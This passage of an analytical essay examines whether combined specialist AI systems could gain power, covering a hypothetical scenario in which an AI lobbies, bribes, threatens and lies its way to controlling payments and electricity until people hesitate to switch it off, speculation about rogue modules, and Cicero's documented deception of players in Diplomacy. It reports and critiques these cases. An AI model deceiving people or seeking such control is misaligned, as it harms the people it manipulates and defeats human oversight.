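This second step is plausible. Hellström and Bensch imagined an experiment in a virtual meeting forum to find out which arguments convince which people, and researchers at the University of Zurich later ran a similar one on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. The Decoder reports that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", the forum's award for changing someone's mind, or about one for every 13 comments. Another program searched users' profiles to tailor the replies to each reader. According to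 Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones in the draft results. The multiple is doubtful, since Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that the study had no controls for trolls, other bots or the way the forum's awards work. Unlike most voters and customers, the people on this forum had also asked for counterarguments.

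Next the system looks for people who already advocate tax cuts, changes to competition law or fewer restrictions on AI, and gives them scholarships and campaign grants. It can do this because it has already been put in charge of such funds, though Hellström and Bensch don't explain why anyone would do that. The system would also struggle to learn whether the grants worked. A shop can compare thousands of customers in a day, but a country passes a particular tax law once, perhaps years after the grant, and there is no otherwise identical country without the grant to compare it with.

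The lobbying gives the system control of salary payments, credit cards and the production and distribution of electricity. This is the weakest step. A change in competition law might allow the company to buy an electricity supplier, but its directors would still have to make the purchase and hand the controls to the AI, and regulators would have to let them. These people all have general understanding, so if they make the arrangements, they are doing part of the coordinator's job. The scenario is then partly about a company that grows powerful with the help of AI, which the argument against combined specialists never ruled out.

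People in the story could still switch the system off, but they hesitate because it runs so much of society that nobody can predict what would happen if they did. The company's owners and employees profit from it, others receive money or influence, and ordinary users enjoy the metaverse. The system learns from the avatars that bribes, threats and lies sometimes work, and it adopts them because nobody programmed any ethical rules into it.

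Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objects to stories of this kind on the grounds that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes checkpoints where people could notice the danger. In this story, every transfer of control is such a checkpoint. The Instacart case supports the objection. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) describes anger on social media and action in Congress over a practice that cost a family at most $1,200 a year. But people can only object to what they know about. The Zurich researchers did not disclose that an AI had written their comments, as they admitted in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers themselves. The hesitation over the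 off switch is also believable, because no country could stop its payment system overnight the way Instacart could stop a price test.

### How many experiments the system would need

A system without understanding could look for a useful sequence of actions by trial and error. With 10 possible actions at each of 6 steps, there are a million (10⁶) possible sequences. If only one works, the system will try about half a million on average before finding it.

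In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models at YouTube to propose, train and test changes to the program that recommends videos. Their agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with between 1 and 10 for engineers working by hand. At 100 a week, a million experiments would take about 190 years.

Instead of trying whole sequences, Hellström and Bensch's system would learn what each action does and then chain these rules together, so that an action that raises money comes before one that costs money. If no action's effect depends on the earlier steps, the system only has to test 10 actions at each of 6 steps. Those 60 experiments would take less than a week at YouTube's rate.

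In politics, the effects usually depend on earlier steps. A campaign grant that helps after a popular product launch might backfire after a pricing scandal. If each effect depends on the action immediately before it, the system needs 10 experiments for the first step and 100 for each of the other five, or 510 in all. If each effect depends on everything that came before, the last step alone needs a million experiments. If, as Fodor worried, anything may be relevant to anything else, the rules don't reduce the number of experiments, and something has to judge which few dependencies matter.

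The system would also have to cope with unreliable rules. If each rule holds nine times in ten, a six-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Checking the result of each step and replanning would help, unless a failed step did lasting damage, such as a bribe that led to a police investigation.

Some searches are much easier than the number of possibilities suggests. If 1,000 of the million sequences work, random trial finds one after about 1,000 attempts. Numerical settings are easier still, because a small change usually has a small effect, so each result helps predict the results of neighbouring values. The YouTube agents tuned four such settings in two weeks by live testing alone, after engineers had tried for several months without success. This would help the system in the story little, because actions such as funding a think tank and lowering a price are not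 points on a common scale.

Prior knowledge helps with all kinds of search. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of their agent, allowing each 70 ideas per run, and scored them on a standardised scale where lower is better. The larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged −0.84 when it could see the full record of past experiments. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.85 with the same record, and the larger model averaged 1.05 without any record. But looking up past results is not always enough. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent built to plan business strategies for testing averaged 8.1 in offline evaluations, compared with 6.7 for the best general model working alone and 5.1 for the best system that added only a search of stored knowledge. A system can therefore make up for a lack of understanding with more experiments, but the number it needs rises steeply when actions depend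 on one another.

### Whether the system is still a specialist

The system has a narrow goal, profit, but broad abilities. By the end of the story it sells, persuades, lobbies, pays wages and runs power stations. A system that does all of this well is not a specialist, so a defender of Bundy could say that the story depends on the general ability it is supposed to do without.

Hellström and Bensch could answer that only the method is general. The same kind of randomised test works on prices, headlines and drug doses, and the person who runs it need not be an expert in any of them. In the version from Hellström's talk, the master system would run the tests and leave the work in each field to specialists.

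But somebody has to decide what to test. Before the grocer can find out whether lighting affects sales, someone has to think of recording both. In a metaverse, the operator's software largely supplies the list of things to test, since it records what avatars buy and determines what they can do. There is no such list in politics, so someone or something would first have to come up with the idea that scholarships for advocates of tax cuts might raise profits ten years later.

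The rules that work on avatars must also work on people. An argument that persuades avatars in a virtual meeting may fail with a parliamentary committee, whose members answer to voters and parties. To predict whether it will fail, the system needs general understanding as premise 4 defines it. The system could instead test the rule again on real politicians, but then the virtual world has spared it little real-world testing, and each failure risks exposing it.

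Hellström and Bensch write that "No 'understanding' of the generated causal relationships is required", but the quotation marks around "understanding" make the claim ambiguous. If they mean that the system need not grasp why a rule holds, as a person would, the coin-tossing grocer shows that they are right about single rules. But premise 4 is about a different ability, judging new situations. If the theorem of Richens and colleagues holds beyond the simple environments it covers, a system able to do everything in the story would contain a world model. The dispute is then partly about whether an accurate model of politics and finance would already count as understanding.

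### Online platforms in place of the metaverse

The metaverse has not grown as the essay supposed. When Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, it hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. Its virtual world, Horizon Worlds, reportedly never had more than a few hundred thousand users a month, according to Financial Express' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Metaverse ambitions scaled down as company kills VR app*. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the total losses of Reality Labs, the division responsible, at close to $88 billion. In March 2026 Meta decided to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets, then partly reversed the decision within days. By November it was removing the feed of virtual worlds from its mobile app for some users (Luna, 2026, *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*).

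Ordinary platforms can fill much of the metaverse's role in the essay, because they can experiment on their users directly. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at Meta that adjusts a live recommender system every three days. One of its jobs was to decide how many candidate videos each of several sources could contribute. The model reads recent statistics and the measured effects of its last three rounds of changes, then proposes new shares. An ordinary program trims any proposal that exceeds the budget. The new shares then go live, and an A/B test measures their effect to inform the next round.

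The first proposal slightly raised the time people spent watching but not the number of viewing sessions. The second overcorrected and had no measurable effect. After several more rounds, a test on millions of users showed 0.16 per cent more sessions.

This system meets all three of Hellström and Bensch's requirements if the live platform counts as the model of the world, but it is still far from their scenario. The model is instructed to "Select only from this set; do not invent actions", people choose the objective, and a person supervises, although Azhar and colleagues expect automatic limits to replace that supervision gradually. The YouTube agents have more freedom. They write new code and have redefined the reward that the recommender is trained to maximise, but engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results.

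Both teams also used a general-purpose language model to propose changes. Wang and colleagues did so because older automatic methods could tune numbers but could not invent a new reward or work out why an experiment had failed. That choice is evidence for premise 4, at least for open-ended changes. Neither system applied what it learned about viewers to another field, so neither tests the move from shopping to politics that the essay depends on.

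Simulated people would be closer to what Hellström and Bensch had in mind, because failed experiments on them do almost no damage. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) proposes replacing live A/B tests with language-model agents that view pages, remember their actions and simulate fatigue. Rules learned from these agents would hold for real people only where the agents imitate them accurately, and checking that requires experiments on real people.

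### The power singularity

Hellström and Bensch expect the process in their story to accelerate, because power enables actions that bring more power. They define a "power singularity" as the point at which an AI has so much power that humans can neither control nor understand how it gains more. Landgrebe and Smith rule out a Singularity in which the system itself changes, but their argument does not apply here, because the system can gain money and authority while staying as it is.

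Hellström and Bensch describe the growth in the system's power as exponential. If a system's power doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times as great after ten years. Exponential growth requires each increase to be proportional to the power already held, but a company with 60 per cent of a market cannot double its share. Rivals and regulators also tend to pay more attention to a company as it grows. Hellström and Bensch do not estimate the growth rate or explain why it should stay constant.

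A better reason to take the idea seriously is that power can reduce the need for understanding. A rich system can afford more failed experiments than a poor one. A system that controls the electricity supply has an equivalent of the lever that resets Ashby's clock, so it needs fewer predictions about what people will do. This makes it plausible that gaining power takes less understanding than premise 4 assumes, though Hellström and Bensch have not demonstrated it. The advantage also comes late in the scenario. The system has to get from selling products to influencing laws while it still controls little and mistakes would harm it most.

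## Specialists joined by hand in a chatbot with a chess engine and in Cicero

Hellström's master system was meant to discover for itself how to use the systems under it. Engineers can also do this in advance by choosing the specialists, deciding where each system's output goes and writing the program that passes it on. Two such combinations test premise 3, that connecting specialists does not fill the gaps between their domains. One is a chatbot that delegates chess to a chess engine, and the other is Cicero, which negotiated with people in a board game.

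### Switches and chains

In 2023 the chatbot ChatGPT was so bad at chess that it often proposed illegal moves. Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any person but can do nothing else. A contributor to an online forum pointed out that year that a short program could easily join the two by sending the moves of a game to Stockfish and relaying its replies. The chatbot would then play better than the world champion. ChatGPT also made mistakes when adding large numbers, but a plug-in already let it pass such problems to Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates exactly.

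The forum writer thought the first systems that look like AGI would probably have this "modular" structure, with a manager program assigning work to experts as a company does, because it is efficient. Stockfish's programmers wrote the rules of chess into it, so it can't make an illegal move, and every part of it is designed to help it win. A language model learns to predict words, and chess is a tiny part of its training text. Even a model that could become good at chess might do better to call Stockfish, just as people use a calculator to multiply large numbers even if they could learn to do it in their heads.

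If the connecting program is a switch, like Bundy's "Big Switch", it sends chess questions to Stockfish, sums to Wolfram Alpha and everything else to the chatbot. Premise 3 is true of switches because each answer comes from a single specialist that could have given it alone. The combination's domain is therefore the union of the three specialists' domains, and it gains no new abilities.

A chain uses one specialist's output as the next one's input. For example, answering whether the number of possible first moves in chess is prime takes two specialists. A chess program can list White's 20 first moves but can't test whether a number is prime, and a calculator can run that test but doesn't have the rules of chess. A switch would fail because it sends the whole question to only one of them. A chain sends the starting position to the chess program and the resulting count to the calculator, which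 correctly finds that 20 is not prime. If the first specialist computes f and the second computes g, a switch offers f(x) or g(x), while a chain offers g(f(x)), which neither specialist can produce alone.

The chatbot and Stockfish also form a chain if the chatbot translates between the player and Stockfish. A player might write that she has pushed the pawn in front of her king two squares. The chatbot turns this into chess notation, Stockfish picks a reply, and the chatbot puts the reply into ordinary English. Someone who doesn't know chess notation can then play a superhuman opponent by conversation.

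The forum writer's most elaborate chain makes video essays. A chatbot writes a script and a voice program reads it aloud. Another program extracts descriptions from the script, and an image generator illustrates them. Further modules could choose topics that attract viewers and upload the result. The writer thought that a single network trained on whole videos would have produced nonsense at the time, but all the parts of the chain were already available.

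So premise 3 is false as a general claim, but each of these chains fills only a gap that a person had noticed. The video chain, for example, has no step that checks whether the script libels anyone. Somebody also needed general understanding to find a useful order, although the program that runs the chain needs none. Five specialists can form 125 chains of three steps if a specialist may appear more than once, and most of these chains are useless, such as one that sends a spoken script to a chess program.

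### Whether a modular system could turn on people

The forum writer calls the coordinator a "governor" and argues that, like the bridge manager, it need not be the smartest part of the system. So if part of a modular system began to work against its users, it might be a module rather than the governor.

The writer considered this less worrying than a rebellion by a single general system. A module might be brilliant at one thing and hopeless at everything else. Even if Stockfish became a malevolent superintelligence, it could still only output chess moves. A system as a whole might be expert in planetary mechanics while nearly all its modules lacked the information that the earth orbits the sun. Modules with different goals might also work against each other. And if rebellion requires a certain level of intelligence, dividing the available computing power among many modules might keep each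 of them below that level.

These are good reasons to expect little from a rebel module. They don't apply to a system whose parts all work as intended towards a harmful end, because then no part has to escape or know what the others know. The writer allowed for something close to this, a "dumb AI attack" in which an unintelligent governor with very effective tools does great damage, but doubted that it would have the general skills to defeat humanity's countermeasures. If that doubt is right, premise 2 holds for a bid for control, but people could still suffer serious harm before the countermeasures worked.

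The writer made an exception for a governor that can modify its modules or build new ones. Such a governor might learn to improve itself, and it would be well placed to send out sub-agents for bad purposes. It would also undermine premise 3 more thoroughly than any fixed chain, because it could build a specialist to fill a gap, which neither the chess chatbot nor Cicero could do.

### Why a chain needs checking

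A long chain can fail even if every specialist in it is good. Suppose each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the final result. A chain of 20 steps then succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A coordinator that sends every task to the right specialist but never checks the results would fail almost two times in three.

Now suppose the coordinator catches 80 per cent of errors, never rejects correct work, and has the specialist try once more whenever it catches one. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong but the coordinator notices and the second attempt is right:

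0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988.

The probability that all twenty such steps succeed is 0.988²⁰, or about 79 per cent. Without checking, the engineers would have to cut the specialists' error rate from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent to get the same result. Checking, which a switch does not do, therefore matters at least as much as routing.

A coordinator helps less if it also sends back correct results. If it still catches 80 per cent of errors and accepts whatever the second attempt produces, the chain succeeds about 71 per cent of the time when it sends back a tenth of the correct results, and about 48 per cent when it sends back half, because many correct results are replaced by second attempts that may be wrong.

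The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable for random errors, but a specialist that fails because the task is outside its domain will probably fail again. Checking can then stop the chain at the failed step, but the task will remain unfinished.

### How Cicero worked

Cicero was a much more ambitious combination, with checks at several points. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes how Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of one country and compete for 34 places called supply centres. On each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. Equal forces usually block each other, so a player who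 wants to advance needs another player's units to support the move.

AI had already beaten people at chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent has no value. Programs usually became good at these games by playing against themselves. Self-play alone fails in Diplomacy, because a program trained only against copies of itself learns habits that human allies do not share.

Cicero joined two main specialists, a language model and a planning program. Meta trained the language model, which was fairly small, on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. Meta had already built a strong player for the version of the game in which players can't talk to each other, and Cicero's strategy owed much to that work and to game theory, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM.

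First, a model trained on human games used the board and the messages so far to estimate how likely each player was to make each possible move. If England had just promised to withdraw a fleet, the model rated a withdrawal as more likely. According to Meta, this part of Cicero also predicted what the other players expected Cicero to do.

The planner then corrected these estimates. It assumed that each player wants a high score but also tends to behave as people usually behave in that situation. For a player i, it looked for the policy πᵢ (a probability for each possible move) that maximises

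uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the estimate from the conversation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from that estimate, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised.

Suppose the conversation suggests an 80 per cent chance that England will keep its promise, but breaking it would raise England's expected share of the points by 0.02. If λ is also 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds of a broken promise by e, about 2.72, which raises its probability from 20 to 40 per cent. If λ is 0.3, the probability hardly changes, and if λ is 0.001, England is practically certain to break its promise. Cicero used six basic values across this range, because some people follow habit and others calculate.

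When Cicero received a message, it estimated what people who write such messages usually do, and then how much the writer would gain by doing something else. It therefore never had to judge whether the message was a lie. This was a simple substitute for one kind of understanding, and it worked because the gains could be calculated in the game.

After predicting the other players' moves, the planner chose Cicero's best response, with a slight preference for moves consistent with what Cicero had said. It then selected an "intent" for the next message, which combined Cicero's own planned moves with the move that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly make. The language model turned the intent into English. For example, an intent in which Cicero enters Bulgaria with Italy's support might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

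The draft then went through several filters. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's intended move look less likely. In sensitive situations, a further filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score by changing what the recipient did. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan.

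Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the loop with a position in which Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. In one version England agreed, and Cicero predicted with 85 per cent confidence that England would retreat and pulled back its own fleet. In another, England replied that it could not trust France, and Cicero attacked. In a third, England agreed on condition that Cicero also move two armies, which would have left Cicero exposed. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies on the coast.

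### The interface between language and strategy

Cicero's designers had to invent the intents that connected its two specialists, a planner that worked with orders to armies and fleets and a language model that worked with words. The millions of human messages came with no record of the moves their writers had in mind.

To supply this record, the designers trained another model to infer the players' moves from their conversation. They left out the 5 per cent of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. Before asking the model about a message, they added invented replies in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would treat the moves as settled. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched those marked by hand 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method. The designers then used the model to label all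 the training messages, and the language model learned to write a message that fitted a given set of moves.

Connecting Cicero's language model to its planning system improved its messages. Expert players rated messages drafted for 126 situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 62 per cent of its messages were consistent with the board and 21 per cent were notably high in quality. When it was also given the board and the intended moves, these figures rose to 87 and 37 per cent.

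Connecting the parts also let each compensate for the other's weaknesses. The supplement to the paper, by Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), describes a model that only imitated people playing England. It had a 94 per cent probability of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model now had an 85 per cent probability of sending it there. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned the correlation but not which came first. The planner removed this weakness because it also calculated whether the move was good. But the planner could not process text, so it needed the language models to interpret the players' messages.

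The designers supplied much of the smaller-scale coordination too. Expert players wrote sample openings for the language model to imitate. The program that scheduled messages tended to send them too late, so the designers used it only to decide whether to send a message, and used a fixed rule to set the timing. They also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because these often led to false statements.

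The nonsense filters show how far narrow checks can replace understanding. The designers trained the classifiers to tell real messages from damaged ones, such as messages with Paris swapped for Picardy, a wrong number or a wrong negation. In a set of 1,448 messages used to adjust the filters, experts had marked 348, or 24 per cent, as nonsense. The filters caught about 90 per cent of these but rejected 63 per cent of all messages, including more than half of the sensible ones. Only about 6 per cent of the messages that passed were nonsense.

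A coordinator can tolerate this many false alarms only if another attempt takes little time. By these figures, Cicero had to write nearly three drafts for every message that passed, and each draft took seconds. The same filter would be impractical in a chain where each attempt took a week in a laboratory.

### How well Cicero played

Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate on each turn. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. In the full list of 83 players it came tenth, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

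None of the messages in those games indicated that a player thought Cicero was an AI, although one person voiced a suspicion afterwards. The short turns probably helped, since people also make mistakes when they hurry.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes later games in which players knew in advance that they would face a bot and were asked to guess which of their opponents it was. The accuracy of their guesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been only as good as the people. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than the human players on average, whichever country it played.

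### Where its strength came from

If Cicero had won by strategy alone, it would be weak evidence against premise 3, since a planner that plays well is still a single specialist. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that strategy was its main strength. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries and only three copies could send messages. Some of these three used full English, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained a copy only about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference within the margin of error, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 more.

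Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Before each round of talks, the human players recorded the moves they were planning, so the researchers could see when somebody switched to a move another player had suggested. Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1 per cent for human players.

Brown and colleagues had found a much larger effect of messaging in their simulations. One copy of Cicero played six programs that imitated human players. It averaged 32.0 per cent of the points when it could send messages and 13.7 per cent, slightly below an equal share, when it could not. But the content of the messages made no visible difference. Cicero did no worse when the designers removed the intents or the nonsense filters, and it did better when it sent more messages. The imitators had learned that people who write to each other a lot are usually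 friends, so they gave way to any player who sent many messages.

Neither set of simulations establishes how much talking helped against people. Messages swayed the imitators too easily, and the copies of Cicero all used the same planner, so they may have predicted each other's moves well enough without messages. Brown and colleagues measured the effect more directly in the league games by counting how often one player supported another's move and the other player made it. The orders Cicero would have given before any talk would have produced about 2.1 of these successful supports a game. The orders it gave after talking produced 2.6, a quarter more. Human players averaged 3.5.

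Together, the language model and the planner did what neither could do alone. The language model's contribution was modest, and it was smallest in persuasion, the skill that an attempt to gain control over real people would need most.

### Deception that no part had planned

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception* after reading transcripts of its games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

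A participant in the forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* had suggested a more innocent explanation for Cicero's broken promises. Cicero can "change its mind" after further messages, so a promise may match its plan when sent but not by the end of the turn. Park and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it offered England any protection.

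No component of Cicero specialised in lying. The designers based each message on the moves Cicero actually intended, partly to keep it honest. But honest messages can warn a victim, so the designers also added the filter that removed messages likely to lower Cicero's score. The filter would tend to remove a draft that revealed an attack and keep one that left England feeling safe. Cicero could therefore mislead England without any component that understood deception, though the transcripts do not show whether the filter was responsible in the North Sea case.

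Another falsehood came from a gap between the specialists. After Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner had no control over such small talk because Cicero's intents covered only military moves. Brown and colleagues list invented personal details among the language model's known faults. People chat about their lives during games, and the model imitated them without any facts to go on.

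Cicero may still have broken fewer promises than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to compare what players had agreed to do with what they then did. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough. Players nevertheless marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

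### Nothing outside the game

Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), stated that the program was "only capable of playing Diplomacy". The interface guaranteed this, because an intent is a list of orders to armies and fleets, and the planner could not form any other kind of plan. Even within the game, Cicero could not plan to ask a question, reveal a secret at a useful moment or explain its actions, because no intent represented these. It also planned its messages around the current turn's moves and ignored their effect on a relationship over the rest of the game.

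Brown and colleagues pointed out that similar methods could be used to teach a conversational partner a skill or to cheat them out of money, while any manipulation by Cicero stayed within the board game. To make Cicero negotiate the sale of a house, engineers would need records of many such negotiations, a list of possible moves, a way to predict each move's value to buyer and seller, and a new set of filters. Most of this would be harder than in Diplomacy. A buyer can offer to pay in cash, ask for the curtains or mention a rival property, real or invented, and someone would have to decide in advance which of these the planner should count as moves.

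## Language models that direct other models

Cicero's designers decided in advance which program would act next and what input it would get. A language model can instead make these decisions for each request. Using a language model also makes it easier to measure how much understanding the decisions take, because researchers can replace the coordinating model, keep the same specialised programs and compare the results.

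### HuggingGPT

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to direct the AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work. ChatGPT handled only text at the time, but many of the shared models were specialists in other tasks, such as finding the objects in a photograph or reading a sentence aloud. Developers usually publish descriptions of their models, so a coordinator that can read them can use specialists that nobody has prepared it to use.

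HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages.

1. ChatGPT plans. It breaks the request into tasks from a fixed list of types and notes which tasks need the results of others.
2. ChatGPT chooses the models. For each task, an ordinary program finds models of the right type and keeps the most downloaded ones, and ChatGPT picks one by its description.
3. The program runs the chosen models and inserts each result wherever a later task needs it.
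4. ChatGPT reads all the results and composes an answer.

In one demonstration, a user supplied a photograph and asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, followed by a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT planned six tasks. A pose detector traced the position of the body in the photograph, and an image generator used the outline to draw the girl. A third model identified the objects in the drawing, a fourth classified it and a fifth wrote a caption. A speech model then read the description aloud. None of these models could have met the request alone. No engineer had assembled this particular chain, although the engineers' standing instructions to ChatGPT included a few worked examples, one of which used a pose detector and an image generator in the same order.

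Shen and colleagues then compared three coordinators, each with the same specialists to choose from. According to human judges, the system satisfied 63 per cent of 130 requests with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, 16 per cent with Vicuna and 7 per cent with Alpaca. Vicuna and Alpaca are open models, each with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Part of the gap may reflect formatting errors more than poor understanding. Only about half of Alpaca's plans would run, and a plan in the wrong format fails even if it is sensible. But 79 per cent of Vicuna's plans would run, and the judges considered only 58 per cent of them sensible.

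GPT-3.5 made a sensible plan for 78 per cent of the requests and a sensible choice of models for 84 per cent. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both right about 66 per cent of the time, which is close to the 63 per cent success rate. So most of the failures seem to have come from the coordinator rather than the specialists. GPT-4, a stronger model, planned better. On complex requests for which experts had written plans, it got 41 per cent of the chains right, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

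These results support premise 4, since the system became much more useful as the coordinator's general ability increased. They are evidence against premise 3, because the connected specialists filled gaps between their domains once a good enough model directed them.

### Small coordinators trained for the job

HuggingGPT's coordinators had no training in coordination beyond the examples in their instructions. In late 2025 NVIDIA and the Japanese company Sakana AI trained small language models specifically to direct much larger ones.

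NVIDIA's coordinator, Orchestrator-8B, has 8 billion parameters. To make it, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, started from Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. The tasks came from a public collection of reasoning problems and from 4,063 artificial tasks in ten fields, including medicine, finance and travel. A failed attempt scored zero. A successful one scored

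R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.

Each m measures something about the attempt, such as how cheap or fast it was or how often it called a particular tool, and each p is the weight a user gives to that measurement. A company with confidential documents, for example, could give a high weight to the use of tools that run on its own computers. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task so that the coordinator could not learn to rely on a single tool.

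In the tests, Orchestrator-8B could call search engines, a program that runs code, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and general models including GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, it scored 37.1 per cent, compared with 35.1 for GPT-5 with search and code tools. On FRAMES, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, Orchestrator-8B scored 76.3 and GPT-5 scored 74.0. Across these two tests, Orchestrator-8B averaged 9 cents and 8 minutes per question, while GPT-5 averaged 30 cents and 20 minutes. Orchestrator-8B also scored higher on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service with tools, by 80.2 to 77.7. That lead is doubtful because OpenAI reports 84.2 for GPT-5, a score that Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

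They also gave the same tools and models to coordinators without special training. The table shows percentage scores on Humanity's Last Exam. A number followed by B at the end of a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Coordinator | With basic tools only | With other models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 |
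| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B | not reported | 37.1 |

Qwen3-8B could answer hardly any of the questions itself, yet it beat GPT-5 as a coordinator because of the models each one called. Call records show that Qwen3-8B sent half of its calls to GPT-5, while GPT-5 sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. Llama-3.3-70B mostly called another copy of itself. GPT-5 delegated poorly despite its high general ability, possibly because it put too much weight on cost. In a pilot study, Su and colleagues had asked coordinators for the best results at the lowest cost.

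Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, 2025) trained Sakana AI's Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, on only 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. The Conductor writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any work starts. For each step, it chooses a worker model, writes an instruction and lists which earlier answers the worker may see. In one plan, the first worker devises a method for counting certain parts of a list, and the second turns that method into a program. The Conductor scored 0 for a plan that software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer.

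The Conductor's workers were GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and four open models or versions of them. For difficult programming problems, it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. When every model could reason at length, the Conductor averaged 77.3 per cent over seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 for Gemini, the best single model on that test.

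The Conductor's lead was larger when its workers could do less alone. When Nielsen and colleagues restricted the models to short answers with minimal reasoning, the Conductor averaged 72.4 per cent over four of the tests, 8.2 points above the best single model. Without the restriction, its lead on the same four tests was 1.1 points. Some of the unrestricted scores were close to 100, which left little room for a lead, but coordination may also matter less when each worker can plan and check its own work.

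The Conductor cost 0.9 cents per question on a general-knowledge test. Asking GPT-5 five times and taking the majority answer cost 1.4 cents and scored slightly lower. At that rate, a single GPT-5 answer would cost about a third as much as the Conductor's.

TRINITY, also from Sakana AI, is the smallest of these coordinators. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, took a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained fewer than 20,000 numbers, about half of them in a small addition to it. The model reads the question and everything the workers have written so far, and its internal state becomes a list of 1,024 numbers, h. The addition multiplies this list by a table of weights, W:

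z = Wh.

The result, z, contains ten scores. Seven determine which model acts next, from the same seven models that the Conductor had, and three determine that model's role. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. TRINITY stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. It discards any text that the small model writes.

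Xu and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary method on problems from the same four areas as the Conductor's. The method tried about 32 slightly different sets of weights at a time, scored each by how often the final answers were right, and combined the better ones into the next starting point.

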